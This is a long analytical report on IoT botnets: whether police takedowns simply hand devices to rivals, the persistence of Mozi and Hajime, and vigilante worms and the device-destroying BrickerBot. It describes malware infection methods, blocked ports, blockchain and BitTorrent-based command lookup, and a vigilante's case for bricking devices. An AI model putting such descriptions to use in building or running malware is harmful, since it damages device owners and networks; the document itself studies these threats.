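A police operation against a botnet removes one competitor on a known date but leaves the insecure devices online. If rivals can reach the same devices, they should take them over, and the total number of infected devices should barely change. The total should fall if only the botnet that was shut down could infect those devices, or if they stayed infected only because its operator kept reinfecting them.

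The devices probably become available to rivals gradually. A bot descended from Mirai can keep running after its command server goes offline, and it blocks the ports it closed for as long as it runs. Rivals that rely on those ports have to wait until the device restarts. In Griffioen's data, router infections lasted 12 hours on average, so many of a seized botnet's devices could be open to infection again within a day or two.

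### Rapper Bot, August 2025

On 6 August 2025, federal agents searched the Oregon home of Ethan Foltz, the alleged administrator of Rapper Bot. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, the agents ended the botnet's ability to attack and took administrative control of it. Rapper Bot had been using roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices, mainly video recorders and routers, and had launched more than 370,000 attacks since April. By 19 August, the department's industry partners had reported no further attacks.

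Roland Dobbins, principal engineer at the network-security company Netscout, told Brian Krebs's news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the remaining botnets had soon divided up the devices. He said that even if an owner cleans an infected device by restarting it, something else generally takes it over within minutes. His account is consistent with Meyer's report that Aisuru absorbed Rapper Bot's devices.

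Dobbins and Meyer both work for companies that sell protection against these attacks, and neither account includes data tracking individual devices. "Within minutes" is also much faster than the average of 33 hours that Griffioen measured in 2018, although a few long gaps raised that average.

Rapper Bot's devices can explain only part of Aisuru's growth. Black Lotus Labs saw Aisuru gain about 150,000 daily bots in September 2025, more than Rapper Bot's total size. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) put Aisuru at 1 to 4 million hosts in the same quarter, so Rapper Bot's devices would make up less than a tenth of it. Aisuru also had other sources of devices. The Chinese security company XLab reported that the group behind Aisuru had allegedly broken into an update server of Totolink, a maker of cheap routers, in April 2025 and used it to distribute malicious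 scripts.

Devices seem to have moved between the two botnets before the police acted. According to the criminal complaint against Foltz, Aisuru appeared to shrink while Rapper Bot was growing (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). In a chat, Foltz was surprised that the rival group had any bots left. Some of the devices Aisuru took in August may therefore have been ones it had lost a few months earlier.

The day before the search, Foltz allegedly told his partner that he had found 32,000 more devices with a flaw nobody else knew about. A rival could infect such devices only if it discovered the same flaw or if they had another known weakness, such as a weak password. The share of a seized botnet that competitors take over depends on how many of its devices they can also infect, which outsiders rarely know.

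### The operation of 19 March 2026

The operation against Aisuru, Kimwolf, Jackskid and Mossad was much larger, since the four botnets had together infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Justice Department said the operation was meant to cut the botnets' communications, prevent further infections and limit or end their attacks. According to court documents, Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, Jackskid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and Mossad 1,000.

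Kimwolf and Jackskid fared very differently afterwards. Nokia reported in June that Kimwolf was no longer active and that record-breaking attacks had slowed. Kimwolf's operators had prepared for a seizure. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* describes how they began directing bots to their command servers using names stored on a blockchain, which no domain registrar can delete. But somebody still has to run the servers and keep the blockchain record up to date. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator on 20 May, three months after the site had named him.

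Jackskid's operator returned within days. Before the operation, Jackskid's bots could reach their command servers through at least 98 addresses under six domain names. Nokia Deepfield and Comcast found that most of these addresses stopped responding. On 23 March a new version appeared that looked up its server on the Ethereum blockchain, as Kimwolf did, and led to only five working addresses. Bots that had only the old domain names probably could not reach the new addresses, so the operator would have had to infect those devices again, in competition with other botnet operators. In July Nokia Deepfield reported that the operator had built a residential proxy into Jackskid, which gave the botnet a second source of income.

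### The botnets that appeared around the same time

At least two of Katana, CECbot and Drifter were already established when all three became known in March 2026, so the timing is weak evidence that they are successors to the four botnets.

Katana already had more than 30,000 bots when Nokia Deepfield published its report on the botnet, the day before the operation. Meyer dates CECbot to 20 March, one day after the seizures, but a Nokia researcher's post, shared by Nokia Deepfield, describes it as the successor to a Mirai variant that used the same command server. CECbot had nine ways of staying on a device and could put the television to sleep so that the viewer would not notice the box still running. Given these features, work on it probably began before the seizures.

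Drifter is the best candidate for a successor. Meyer dates it to 28 March, found that its code was independent of the others, and links it to an attack of 2.6 terabits per second from 80,000 devices. Some of those devices may have belonged to Kimwolf or Jackskid nine days earlier, but this is a guess based on the timing. Nokia Deepfield counted at least six operators competing for the same devices when it announced Drifter.

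These competitors had a reason to appear even without the police operation. On 2 January, Synthient disclosed the proxy flaw that Kimwolf used to spread. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, and that several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same pool of devices. The operation may have left them more devices to take, but they were already competing more than two months before it.

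### Attacks and botnet sizes later in 2026

By June, Nokia was tracking more than 20 smaller botnets in Kimwolf's place. The median attack now came from 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands, but attacks were at least as frequent as before, at up to 10,000 a day. Most of the compromised home devices were still compromised, and other attackers had installed their own backdoors on them, so those attackers can still get in even if a proxy company fixes the original flaw.

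The rise in the number of devices attacking each day, described earlier, does not show that the operation failed. Nokia's June figure of 8 to 9 million covers a year that includes Kimwolf's growth in late 2025, and Nokia gives no figures for the weeks just before and after 19 March.

Attack size is an unreliable guide to the number of infected devices. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks in its "1 Tbps club", those above one terabit per second, in the first half of the year. In its summary of the same report, Cloudflare (2026) gives a 519% rise in the very largest attacks and attributes much of it to reflection. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to ordinary servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim, so a few machines can produce a great deal of traffic. Meyer found almost no forged addresses in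 the attacks from Aisuru and Kimwolf, so the surge in reflection is weak evidence of who held those botnets' devices.

Cloudflare's (2026) report for July to September is titled "More swarms, fewer giants", which fits Nokia's description of many small botnets. The largest new one with a published size is probably Dysphoria. An Azerbaijani government alert, *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, puts it at about 200,000 devices, a small fraction of Kimwolf's peak. Dysphoria gets into routers and cameras through weak Telnet and SSH passwords and known flaws, much as botnets did before the proxy flaw.

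The remaining operators also put more work into keeping what they had. Nokia Deepfield found that Datasurge, a Mirai descendant it described around June, had more code for detecting and killing rivals than for attacking. Its operator can briefly switch this protection off to install an update. TerraBot, from about the same time, exploits a flaw in the Android debugging service that lets it skip the login check. Other botnets need a TV box with the check turned off, so TerraBot can take devices they can't.

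### Mozi, the botnet that outlived its shutdown

Mozi, which appeared in September 2019, was a *peer-to-peer botnet*. Its bots passed orders and updates to each other over a network based on the file-sharing system BitTorrent, so there was no command server whose seizure would have stopped it. Each bot also stored a copy of the malware, which new victims downloaded directly from that bot.

In late 2023 either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities used this update system to replace Mozi with a program that stopped all network activity. Many people described the result as a complete takedown.

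Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for surviving Mozi bots in 2025 and reported the results in *MoZombie*, a paper for the 2026 security conference DIMVA. For ten months, they ran roughly 2,000 internet addresses that accepted any connection but offered no real service. A Mozi bot sends its attack as soon as a connection opens, without checking what is at the other end, so they could record the attack and recognise Mozi by its file name and download method. For about four months, they also searched for bots every five minutes by asking known ones for their lists of other bots, which Mozi bots provide without a password.

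A study after the shutdown found an average of 12,501 hosts a day infected with Mozi. Earlier studies had found between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so the botnet was not much smaller than before. None of these studies counted the bots just after the update that shut Mozi down. The number may have fallen steeply and recovered, or the update may never have reached many of them.

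Mozi survived through constant new infections, since most infections were short. Half lasted less than 10.5 hours, and the average was about 49 hours. Changes of IP address did not distort these figures, because Mozi generates a new identifier for each infection. For the total to hold steady, each infection must lead to about one new infection before it ends.

Mozi's bots can infect new devices without an operator because they find a victim, break in and supply the malware themselves. Griffioen argued that most Mirai strains depend on operators who reseed them from a few loading servers. *MoZombie* compares Mozi, for which Mohammed and colleagues counted 165,989 download servers, with an active botnet that used seven. Seizing those seven would probably halt that botnet's new infections, at least until its operator replaced them, but Mozi's servers are home devices, and nobody can seize that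 many.

The bots' links to one another depend on a much smaller group. Mohammed and colleagues identified 710 bots that appeared repeatedly in other bots' lists, and almost 97% of bots had listed at least one of them. Of the 710, 83 stayed active throughout the measurements. Mohammed and colleagues suggest breaking up the network by removing these well-connected bots. That would make it harder to send orders but might not stop the infections, since each bot carries its own copy of the malware.

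Mozi also needs insecure devices, and these have not run out. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022, and Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions of the malware or new commands during the study. Even so, infections in Pakistan rose sharply in early September 2025. Infected addresses at one internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, and most of the attacks from the affected networks exploited a flaw in old Netgear routers. Mohammed and colleagues suspect someone had connected old equipment to the network, but they could not confirm it.

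The 2023 update removed the Mozi malware from devices, but enough of them remained open to infection for Mozi to keep spreading, so the cleanup was undone without a rival botnet. Mozi's old commands are also still circulating, and Mohammed and colleagues think the original operators could revive the botnet.

### How much passes to rivals

The best evidence that a takedown only hands devices to rivals is the Rapper Bot case and Nokia's report of new backdoors on devices that were already compromised. But even if rivals take over every device, attacks may become weaker if the devices are split among several botnets. If twenty operators each took 25,000 devices from a botnet of 500,000, no single operator could send the traffic of all of them, and customers who wanted a very large attack would have to hire several botnets at once. Smaller targets would gain little, since 25,000 devices are more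 than enough to knock most websites offline.

Google's action in January 2026 against IPIDEA, a residential proxy network through which attackers reached many TV boxes, produced a clearer fall, at least in one country. Nokia Deepfield reports a sharp and lasting drop in American proxy traffic. The United States had been the source of 75% of the attack volume from residential proxies in 2025. Nokia also reports that criminals who had been installing IPIDEA's software on hacked video recorders switched to versions with replacement addresses, then to one with a single fallback address, and then stopped installing it.

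Traffic grew elsewhere, with Brazil and other Latin American countries making up much of the difference, and the proxy networks were back to their earlier size within weeks. Nokia's article is unclear about what caused the American drop. The main text presents it as a result of the March operation, but a caption attributes it to the action against IPIDEA.

A botnet that returns after a takedown may consist entirely of new devices. Badbox, a network made up mostly of TV boxes sold with malware already installed, was disrupted in 2024, and the FBI later warned of a successor, Badbox 2.0. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Badbox 2.0 infected some boxes before sale and others when their owners downloaded apps during setup. Each new infected box sold can replace one that a takedown cut off, so the operators don't need to take over devices from other criminals.

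A proper test would list the devices in a botnet just before its seizure and check each one daily for several weeks, recording whether it was clean, still had the old malware or had a rival's, and whether it was still open to attack. The test would also need similar devices from a botnet that the police left alone, to measure how often devices switch strains anyway. In Griffioen's six-week study, 14% of infected devices did so at least once without a takedown. Only switching above the normal rate would count as an effect of the takedown. Because home devices change addresses, the list would need a more stable way to identify them, such as Mozi's identifiers, which stay the same for the length of one infection.

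Internet providers could supply the comparison group if some start blocking traffic between their customers' devices and known command servers months before others do. Researchers could then compare the two sets of devices over the same period. A Latin American provider began blocking this traffic on 7 May 2026, and the attack traffic leaving its network fell at once by an amount Nokia describes as terabit-scale. Blocking may also leave rivals fewer openings than a clean-up that removes the malware without fixing the security flaw, because the malware stays on the device and may keep competitors out.

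Police may already have some of the data for the first part of the test. Agents who control a botnet, as they did with Rapper Bot, may be able to see which devices still connect to it and when they stop. The Justice Department's announcement of that case includes no figures on what happened to the devices.

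## Worms that closed the door and left devices working

A takedown stops one botnet operator but leaves the insecure devices open to the next. A few programmers have released worms to infect such devices before criminals do and block later attacks, without asking the owners. The best documented, Hajime, competed with Mirai for the same devices, but the idea is older than both.

### Welchia and Wifatch

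On 11 August 2003 the Blaster worm began to spread among Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared a week later. It got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer so that the patch took effect. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia's repairs could last, because the patch stayed on the computer after the worm had gone. But its search for new victims could overload networks. Before attacking an address, Welchia sent it a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is there. When enough infected computers did this at once, they could slow the network for everyone on it, including people who had already patched their computers. The traffic disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

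Linux.Wifatch infected routers and cameras in 2014 and 2015 by guessing weak passwords. It then removed other malware, shut down Telnet and left a message advising the owner to change the password. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) attributes Wifatch to a group calling itself the White Team.

The White Team published Wifatch's source code, according to the trade magazine siliconindia. In notes released with the code, the team gave its reasons as learning, understanding, fun and, last, the owners' security. It regretted using other people's devices but argued that stopping other malware saved more bandwidth and electricity than Wifatch used. It also told owners not to rely on its good intentions, because someone could steal the key that controlled the worm or find a bug in the code.

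### How Hajime got in and what it blocked

In October 2016, days after Mirai's source code became public, two researchers at the company Rapidity Networks set up honeypots to catch a live copy of Mirai. On 5 October they caught a different worm that behaved much like it. Edwards and Profetis (2016) named it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning", because Mirai means "future". The worm's first configuration file contains the date 26 September, which suggests that its author released it before Mirai's code was public, so it probably contains none of that code.

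Hajime probed random addresses for Telnet and at first tried 12 username and password pairs in a fixed order. By April 2017 it had Mirai's whole list, so it could enter almost the same devices. It had two more pairs, which Radware's *Hajime* (2017) identifies as factory logins for certain wireless routers. It had also begun to choose passwords to suit the device. If the login greeting named the router maker MikroTik, for example, Hajime tried MikroTik's factory login first.

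After infecting a device, Hajime blocked incoming connections to ports 23 and 5358, used for Telnet, and ports 7547 and 5555, used by internet providers for remote management. Neither Symantec nor later researchers who reverse-engineered Hajime describe a routine that kills rival malware already on the device. Mirai closes Telnet while it runs, so Hajime could usually have taken over a Mirai-infected device only after a restart.

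About every ten minutes, Hajime displayed a message on the device's terminal, which few router owners look at. In it, the worm's author claimed to be "Just a white hat, securing some systems," meaning a hacker who breaks into systems to protect them. Hajime accepts only messages signed with its controller's secret key, so Symantec had little doubt that the message came from the real author. The signature doesn't prove that the author was telling the truth.

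The configuration file that Edwards and Profetis printed in October 2016 contained no such message. The worm's author must have written it later, since it is signed "Hajime Author" and the researchers had invented the name "Hajime". The author also fixed the bugs the researchers had reported, after which their methods for detecting the worm stopped working.

### Control through BitTorrent's directory

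Hajime has no command server. Its bots find each other through BitTorrent's distributed hash table, a public directory spread across BitTorrent users' computers. BitTorrent programs use it to look up which computers hold a particular file.

To find a file, a Hajime bot calculates a lookup key from the file's name and the day's date. The directory returns the addresses of other bots that hold the file. The bot downloads the file from one of them, checks the author's signature and announces that it can now supply the file too. Bots get the configuration file this way. It lists the current versions of Hajime's two programs, one for communicating with other bots and one for finding and infecting new devices.

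Blocking Hajime's communications would harm other people. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019) consider having BitTorrent programs refuse Hajime's lookup keys. Hajime's controller could then have the bots use the keys of legitimate files, and the programs would block those files too. Blocking the bots' IP addresses would also cut off people with uninfected devices who share an address with a bot.

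The same open directory made Hajime unusually easy to measure, because anyone who knew the file names could calculate the day's lookup keys and ask for the list of bots.

### How many devices Hajime held

Herwig and colleagues did this every 16 minutes from 26 January to 31 May 2018, often enough to catch each directory entry before it expired after 32 minutes. They also announced themselves as suppliers of Hajime's files and recorded which bots contacted them. They then connected to each bot they had found, exchanged encryption keys with it and disconnected.

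Until late March, researchers counted about 40,000 Hajime bots in any 20-minute period. On 24 March, Hajime's author released an update with an exploit for MikroTik routers, taken from leaked CIA documents. Most bots check for updates at midnight UTC. The average number of bots rose from 42,674 in the last hour of 24 March to 71,026 in the next hour and 93,467 a day later. On 8 May, the author added an exploit for a type of fibre-optic router, using flaws that other researchers had disclosed ten days before. Thirty-one hours later, the number of bots peaked at 95,746. By the end of May, it had fallen back to about 42,000.

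The new bots were different kinds of device in different countries. The number of bots in Russia rose from about 500 to 5,963 within ten hours of the March update, while South Korea, Turkey and Mexico saw almost no change. Mexico supplied most of the new bots in May. Censys's scans identified 0.79% of Hajime's devices as MikroTik routers the day before the March update and 80.29% the day after. The botnet's doubling can't easily explain so large a share, so the scans probably recognised MikroTik routers more readily than Hajime's other hosts.

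Herwig and colleagues collected 10,536,174 different keys over the four months. One device can account for many of these keys, because a bot makes a new one whenever Hajime's main program starts. A router that restarted and was reinfected every day would have had 126 keys by the end of the study. A bot also gets a new key when it installs an update to the main program. On average, the study found about 84,000 new keys a day, roughly twice the number of bots active at any one time.

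Keys are still better than internet addresses for counting the bots active at a given moment. Böck, Levin and colleagues warn in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* that counting addresses can greatly overestimate a botnet's size, but with Hajime it overestimated the number of bots in some countries and underestimated it in others. During a quiet period in March 2018, each key in Brazil appeared at 1.33 addresses on average, while in China an average of 3.68 keys shared each address.

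Earlier estimates varied much more. Edwards and Profetis calculated theirs by multiplying the 70 to 100 attacks that each honeypot received per day by the number of addresses Hajime could probe, then dividing by the 2 million attempts a day that they assumed one device could make. *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet*, published on Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, gives two counts for April 2017, one of the hosts that the directory listed as supplying Hajime's configuration file and one of the hosts that requested it.

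| Date | Source | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Edwards and Profetis | Devices needed to produce the attacks on honeypots | 130,000–185,000 |
| April 2017 | Symantec | Devices, by a "modest" estimate | Tens of thousands |
| April 2017 | Securelist | Hosts supplying the configuration file | 15,888 |
| April 2017 | Securelist | Hosts requesting the configuration file | 297,499 |
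| January–March 2018 | Herwig and colleagues | Bots reached within 20 minutes | About 40,000 |
| May 2018 | Herwig and colleagues | The same, at the peak | 95,746 |

Securelist considers its higher figure better because the directory shows most of the hosts that request a file but not most of those that supply it. However, that figure counts every host seen during the research period, so fewer must have been infected at any one time.

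### Whether Hajime needs its author

*Is Hajime botnet dead?* (2017), by 360 Netlab, a research group at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, reports that Hajime infections fell in the second half of July 2017, when its author released no updates, and rose again in August when the updates resumed. This could mean that Hajime depends on its author maintaining it, much as Griffioen thinks Mirai depends on operators who reseed it.

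Data from the following winter suggest otherwise. Herwig and colleagues found no updates between 30 October 2017 and 17 March 2018, yet the number of bots held steady at about 40,000 from late January. Old devices left the botnet and new ones joined throughout. Hajime's bots find victims and supply the malware themselves. Mozi's bots do the same, and that botnet has kept running for years without new commands.

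The latest measurement of Hajime is in 360 Netlab's *P2P Botnets*, which reports a steady number of bots from August to November 2022. Hajime was larger than Mozi and had more bots in Iran than in any other country. Malpedia's *Hajime*, a catalogue page of research on the worm, listed nothing newer in March 2026.

A little indirect evidence about Hajime's size comes from 2025. Mozi accounted for 80.8% of the addresses that sent software exploits to the honeypots of Mohammed and colleagues, which leaves less than a fifth for Hajime and everything else. If Hajime had still been larger than Mozi, one might expect its share to be higher. But these honeypots offered no real service, so this count would have missed a worm that waited for a login prompt before trying passwords. Hajime may have shrunk, or it may spread mostly through Telnet passwords.

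### Did Hajime reduce Mirai infections?

Hajime appeared in autumn 2016, targeted the same devices as Mirai, and kept Mirai out of those it infected. Mirai shrank from a peak of 600,000 devices in late November to about 100,000 by the end of February. The timing suggests that Hajime may have contributed to the decline, but does not prove it.

Herwig and colleagues used failed attacks to gather some data on the two worms' competition for routers with the remote-management flaw, which Mirai began to exploit in November 2016 and Hajime a month later. The exploit put commands where a router expects the name of a time server. A router without the flaw tried to look up the commands as a name, and because they were not a valid name, the query ended up at one of the root servers at the top of the Domain Name System. Hajime's commands contained the attacking bot's address, whereas Mirai's usually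 named a central server, so the researchers could tell from the queries which worm had attacked the router.

For more than 15 months, Herwig and colleagues collected a fifth of all queries reaching one of the 13 DNS root servers. Of the 125 million failed attacks they identified, 96.6% came from Hajime and 3.3% from Mirai.

These percentages count only attacks on routers that neither worm could infect this way, so they don't show that Hajime held more routers. They probably also undercount Mirai's attacks, because local DNS servers cache failed lookups for a while and don't pass on repeats. Mirai's attacks reused the same few server names, while Hajime's contained a different address for each bot, so more of Hajime's lookups would have reached the root server.

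Mirai lost about 500,000 devices in three months, and shortly afterwards Symantec estimated Hajime's size in the tens of thousands. Even if all of Hajime's devices would otherwise have carried Mirai, they would account for only a small part of the fall. Hajime could also have had an indirect effect, because a device that doesn't run Mirai can't pass it on. Griffioen found in 2018 that each Mirai infection caused only about one more, so even a modest loss of available devices could have affected its spread.

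Deutsche Telekom's patch and the steps that other providers seem to have taken on their networks explain the fall in Mirai infections at least as well. Competition among Mirai's variants is a weaker explanation, because a device that passes from one variant to another still counts as a Mirai infection. The total falls only if the competition crashes devices or the new variant sends probes that researchers don't recognise.

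Colombia allows a rough check on whether Hajime took over the devices Mirai lost. Mirai infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 38,589 between September and February. If Hajime had taken over those devices, Colombia should have been one of its main countries in April 2017, but it was not in Securelist's top ten by hosts requesting Hajime's file. Australia, in tenth place, had 9,436 such hosts, so Hajime held at most a quarter as many devices in all of Colombia as Mirai had lost at this one provider.

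Vietnam looks different. Mirai infections at the provider VNPT fell by about 90% over the same period, but in April Vietnam was the source of 20% of the addresses from which Hajime attacked Securelist's honeypot, more than any other country, as one would expect if Hajime had moved into devices that Mirai lost. The attacks also suggest that Vietnamese providers had not blocked Telnet everywhere. But Securelist's figure covers the whole country, so Hajime's bots may have been on networks other than VNPT's. By 2018 Vietnam had only 0.42% of Hajime's keys, so any large presence there had not lasted.

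Hajime did not end Mirai. In early 2018, when Hajime had about 40,000 bots, Griffioen recorded about 27,000 new infections a day by Mirai and its variants. Censys finds that Mirai's method still works largely unchanged on the same kinds of device, nearly ten years after the code became public.

Two existing datasets may provide better evidence. Griffioen's records list the addresses infected with Mirai in early 2018, and Herwig and colleagues have the addresses of Hajime's bots from January to May. If the two sets overlap in time, researchers could check whether devices infected with Hajime were free of Mirai, and how soon Mirai returned after Hajime disappeared. Addresses that change or serve several devices would cause some errors, but comparing only a few hours at a time would reduce them.

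This would still show only that the two worms seldom shared a device. Researchers could use the dates of Hajime's updates to test whether it reduced the total. On 11 January 2017, for instance, its author gave bots with one type of processor the exploit for the remote-management flaw, and the number of addresses attacking through that flaw rose from 2,275 to 4,031 within hours. If Hajime was displacing Mirai, Mirai infections should have fallen soon afterwards among routers with this flaw, but not among cameras and recorders without it. A patch from one provider would instead have reduced infections only on that provider's network.

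### The case for such worms

The best argument for Hajime is that nobody else was going to fix these devices. Many come with a preset password, which owners often can't change, according to Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky in eWEEK's *Hajime Botnet Malware Observed Infecting 300,000 Unsecure IoT Devices*. Symantec says a lasting repair requires new firmware, the device's built-in software. The update process differs for every model and sometimes requires physical access to the device. If the owner does nothing, a worm will probably infect the device, and one that launches no attacks is preferable to Mirai.

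Hajime's observed behaviour fits its author's claim. Securelist had observed no attack by April 2017, and Herwig and colleagues knew of none when they published in 2019. An operator who wanted to rent out 40,000 bots could have started years earlier. Hajime also seems to run well on the devices it infects, judging by how long its infections lasted on one network in Griffioen's study.

Hajime's speed supports this argument too. Its author exploited the fibre-optic router flaws ten days after their disclosure, when few owners would have heard of them. Criminals also exploit newly disclosed flaws quickly, and a manufacturer's patch might have come too late for many of these routers.

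### The case against

The protection was short-lived. In the version that Symantec and Radware examined in 2017, a restart removed both Hajime and its port blocks, as it removed Mirai. Half of the infections that Herwig and colleagues measured in early March 2018 lasted less than 5.6 hours.

Restarts may not be the only reason Hajime infections ended. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and about once a month in developed ones, yet Hajime infections were shorter in the United States than in Brazil or India. Crashes or lost connections may also have ended many infections.

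On 26 March 2018, Hajime's author enabled it to survive restarts on the type of processor most of its bots used. Half of the infections in mid-April lasted more than 6.9 hours, slightly longer than before, but the new MikroTik routers may have caused the increase. Infection lengths can't show whether the change worked, because a bot that survived a restart would probably still make a new key and be counted as a new infection.

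The protection was also incomplete. Hajime got into MikroTik and fibre-optic routers through their web interfaces, which use port 80 and similar ports. Herwig and colleagues list four blocked ports, and none of these is among them. Going by their description, Hajime left open the flaws it had used on these routers, so a rival could have used them too. The list also omits port 2323, which Mirai scans for Telnet as well.

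Hajime may also have hindered lasting repairs. According to Radware, it deleted a firewall rule that some internet providers probably used for their own staff's access, and it blocked the ports for remote management. Providers could no longer connect to an infected router to fix it, though routers that regularly contact the provider might still have received updates. A patch from a provider is the best explanation for the largest drop in Mirai infections, so a worm that makes such patches harder to deliver could do more harm than good.

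Scanning puts a load on other people's networks, as Welchia had shown. Edwards and Profetis estimated that Hajime made 260 to 370 billion attack attempts a day, and in spring 2017 it accounted for nearly half of the malware activity in Radware's honeypots. During the MikroTik campaign of March 2018, 360 Netlab's *Quick summary about the Port 8291 scan* counted 585,000 scanning sources in Brazil alone. Still, Hajime is not known to have caused outages like Welchia's. In IBTimes UK's *Hajime*, Waylon Grange of Symantec said the worm's author had designed it not to slow networks down.

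The hardest objection to answer is that Hajime's author is unknown and can open a command line on any infected device and send new programs to all of them. Edwards and Profetis noticed that the program files were created at hours that suit someone living in Europe. Herwig and colleagues suspect the Netherlands, because Hajime avoids three blocks of addresses linked to a Dutch provider and the first attack through the remote-management flaw came from there. Hajime also hides its files and running programs, which makes it harder for network administrators to find and repair infected devices. The author may have hidden them from rival malware, but a criminal would also hide them.

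Even an honest author could lose control of a worm. The first version of Hajime had a fault in its encryption that let Edwards and Profetis work out how the bots communicated. The author fixed it, and files now need a valid signature, so anyone trying to take over the botnet would have to steal the signing key. In August 2017, 360 Netlab found a correctly signed configuration file that lacked the usual white-hat message and listed programs for the type of processor used in PCs. Its researchers wondered whether someone had stolen the key, but thought it more likely that the author was planning to expand to PCs. Edwards and Profetis had already found that processor type in Hajime's configuration in October 2016, so only the missing message was unusual.

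Whoever holds the key could turn Hajime into an attack botnet within about a day. Herwig and colleagues found that nearly all bots switched to a new version of the main program soon after the midnight check. Radware points out that a new controller could use the bots to flood websites with traffic, watch people through their cameras or disable every infected device in a chosen city.

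## Malware that destroyed insecure devices

In March 2017, while Hajime was still spreading, someone began breaking into and destroying the same kinds of cameras, recorders and routers. Hajime's protection usually ended when the device restarted. Destroying a device could have a more lasting effect, but it harmed whoever owned the device or relied on it.

### What Radware's honeypot recorded

On 20 March one of Radware's honeypots began receiving logins followed by commands that would have ruined a real device. Radware's *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) describes two versions of the program, which started within an hour of each other. The first made 1,895 attempts in four days and then stopped. The second had made 333 attempts and was still active when Radware published its alert in early April.

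BrickerBot broke into devices the same way Mirai did, by trying factory passwords over Telnet. It then overwrote the device's storage with random data, deleted its files, cut its route to the internet and changed a system setting so that it could barely run any programs. According to Radware's *New Malware Intentionally Bricks IoT Devices* (2017), an infected device stopped working within seconds. The owner would have to reinstall its firmware, which few people know how to do with a camera, or replace the device.

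Pascal Geenens, who discovered BrickerBot, explains in Radware's *Virtual Case Notes* (2017) that it ran on a limited number of infected devices and attacked others from there. It did not copy itself to its targets. Most of the devices behind the first version were Ubiquiti wireless equipment with outdated software. BrickerBot's author therefore needed a botnet too and had to leave some insecure devices working.

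The number of attempts does not measure how many devices BrickerBot destroyed, because a honeypot can receive the same attack repeatedly, while a real device drops off the internet after the first successful one. But a single honeypot recorded these attempts, and BrickerBot presumably attacked many other addresses. BrickerBot's author later wrote that Radware's report had forced him to find better ways of recognising honeypots, so they may have missed many of the later attacks.

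ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial computer security, published an alert on 12 April. *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017) repeats Radware's findings and advises owners to change factory passwords, switch off Telnet and update Ubiquiti equipment. It contains no separate count of attacks or victims, so it is not independent evidence of BrickerBot's scale.

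### Janit0r's case for destroying devices

Later in April, someone using the name Janit0r told Catalin Cimpanu, a reporter at the news site Bleeping Computer, that he had written BrickerBot. Silicon UK reports that Victor Gevers confirmed this. Gevers chaired the GDI Foundation, a group that warns organisations about servers they have left exposed.

Janit0r said he had expected the huge DDoS attacks of 2016 to force the industry to act, but after a few months he concluded that conventional methods would take too long. Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims* quotes his aims of keeping botnets to a manageable size and making people aware of the problem. He hoped to give governments and manufacturers another year, and to make insecure devices a problem for the companies that made and sold them. He compared the project to chemotherapy, which harms the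 patient but may be better than leaving the disease alone.

Gizmodo's *This Hacker Is My New Hero* sided with BrickerBot's creator. It quotes his argument that a car or power tool whose safety feature failed nine times out of ten would be withdrawn from sale at once, and that insecure devices deserve the same treatment. But unlike the owners of most recalled products, BrickerBot's victims were not told what was wrong or offered a repair or refund.

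Janit0r also claimed that BrickerBot first tried to secure a device and destroyed it only as "plan B". In Radware's recordings, the damage begins straight after the login, with no attempt to secure the device. He may have secured devices in some other way. In his retirement statement, *Internet Chemotherapy* (Janit0r, 2017), he describes a separate tool that took over and secured hundreds of thousands of internet providers' routers, and says he had started a non-destructive clean-up in 2015. He kept the tool private because he considered it too dangerous to publish, so nobody can check how it worked.

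In a statement published on 10 December 2017, Janit0r claims to have disabled more than 10 million devices in 13 months, but calls the result a temporary "band-aid". He asks readers to complain to providers that leave control ports open to the internet, to buy only from manufacturers that provide security updates, and to lobby for better laws. He also wants courts to hold owners, providers or manufacturers liable when attackers use their devices to cause damage.

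BrickerBot's creator gave two reasons for stopping. His statement mentions threats to his safety. SC Media's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* quotes an email in which he worried that his success was making the danger look smaller than it was. Researchers' warnings about new botnets seemed exaggerated if he then disabled the devices. This is a problem for his argument, because he had also wanted to raise awareness.

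### Ten million devices, and the outages that others confirmed

Janit0r is the only source for the figure of 10 million. He had earlier claimed 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than 2 million by late April, so to reach 10 million by December he would have had to disable about 35,000 a day. Geenens thought even 2 million was probably too high, though he accepted that BrickerBot could have gone unnoticed for some time, since owners would assume their device had failed. Janit0r may also have counted some devices more than once, because many of those he disabled could be repaired and attacked again.

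Some of the outages he mentions certainly happened. In April 2017, thousands of customers of Sierra Tel, a small provider in California, lost their connection. The company said in Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* that attackers had reset one model of Zyxel modem to its factory settings, which left it unable to log in to the network. Staff installed new software on the modems customers brought in and closed the security hole. They also used up all 1,500 replacements in stock. Repairs took nearly two weeks, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*.

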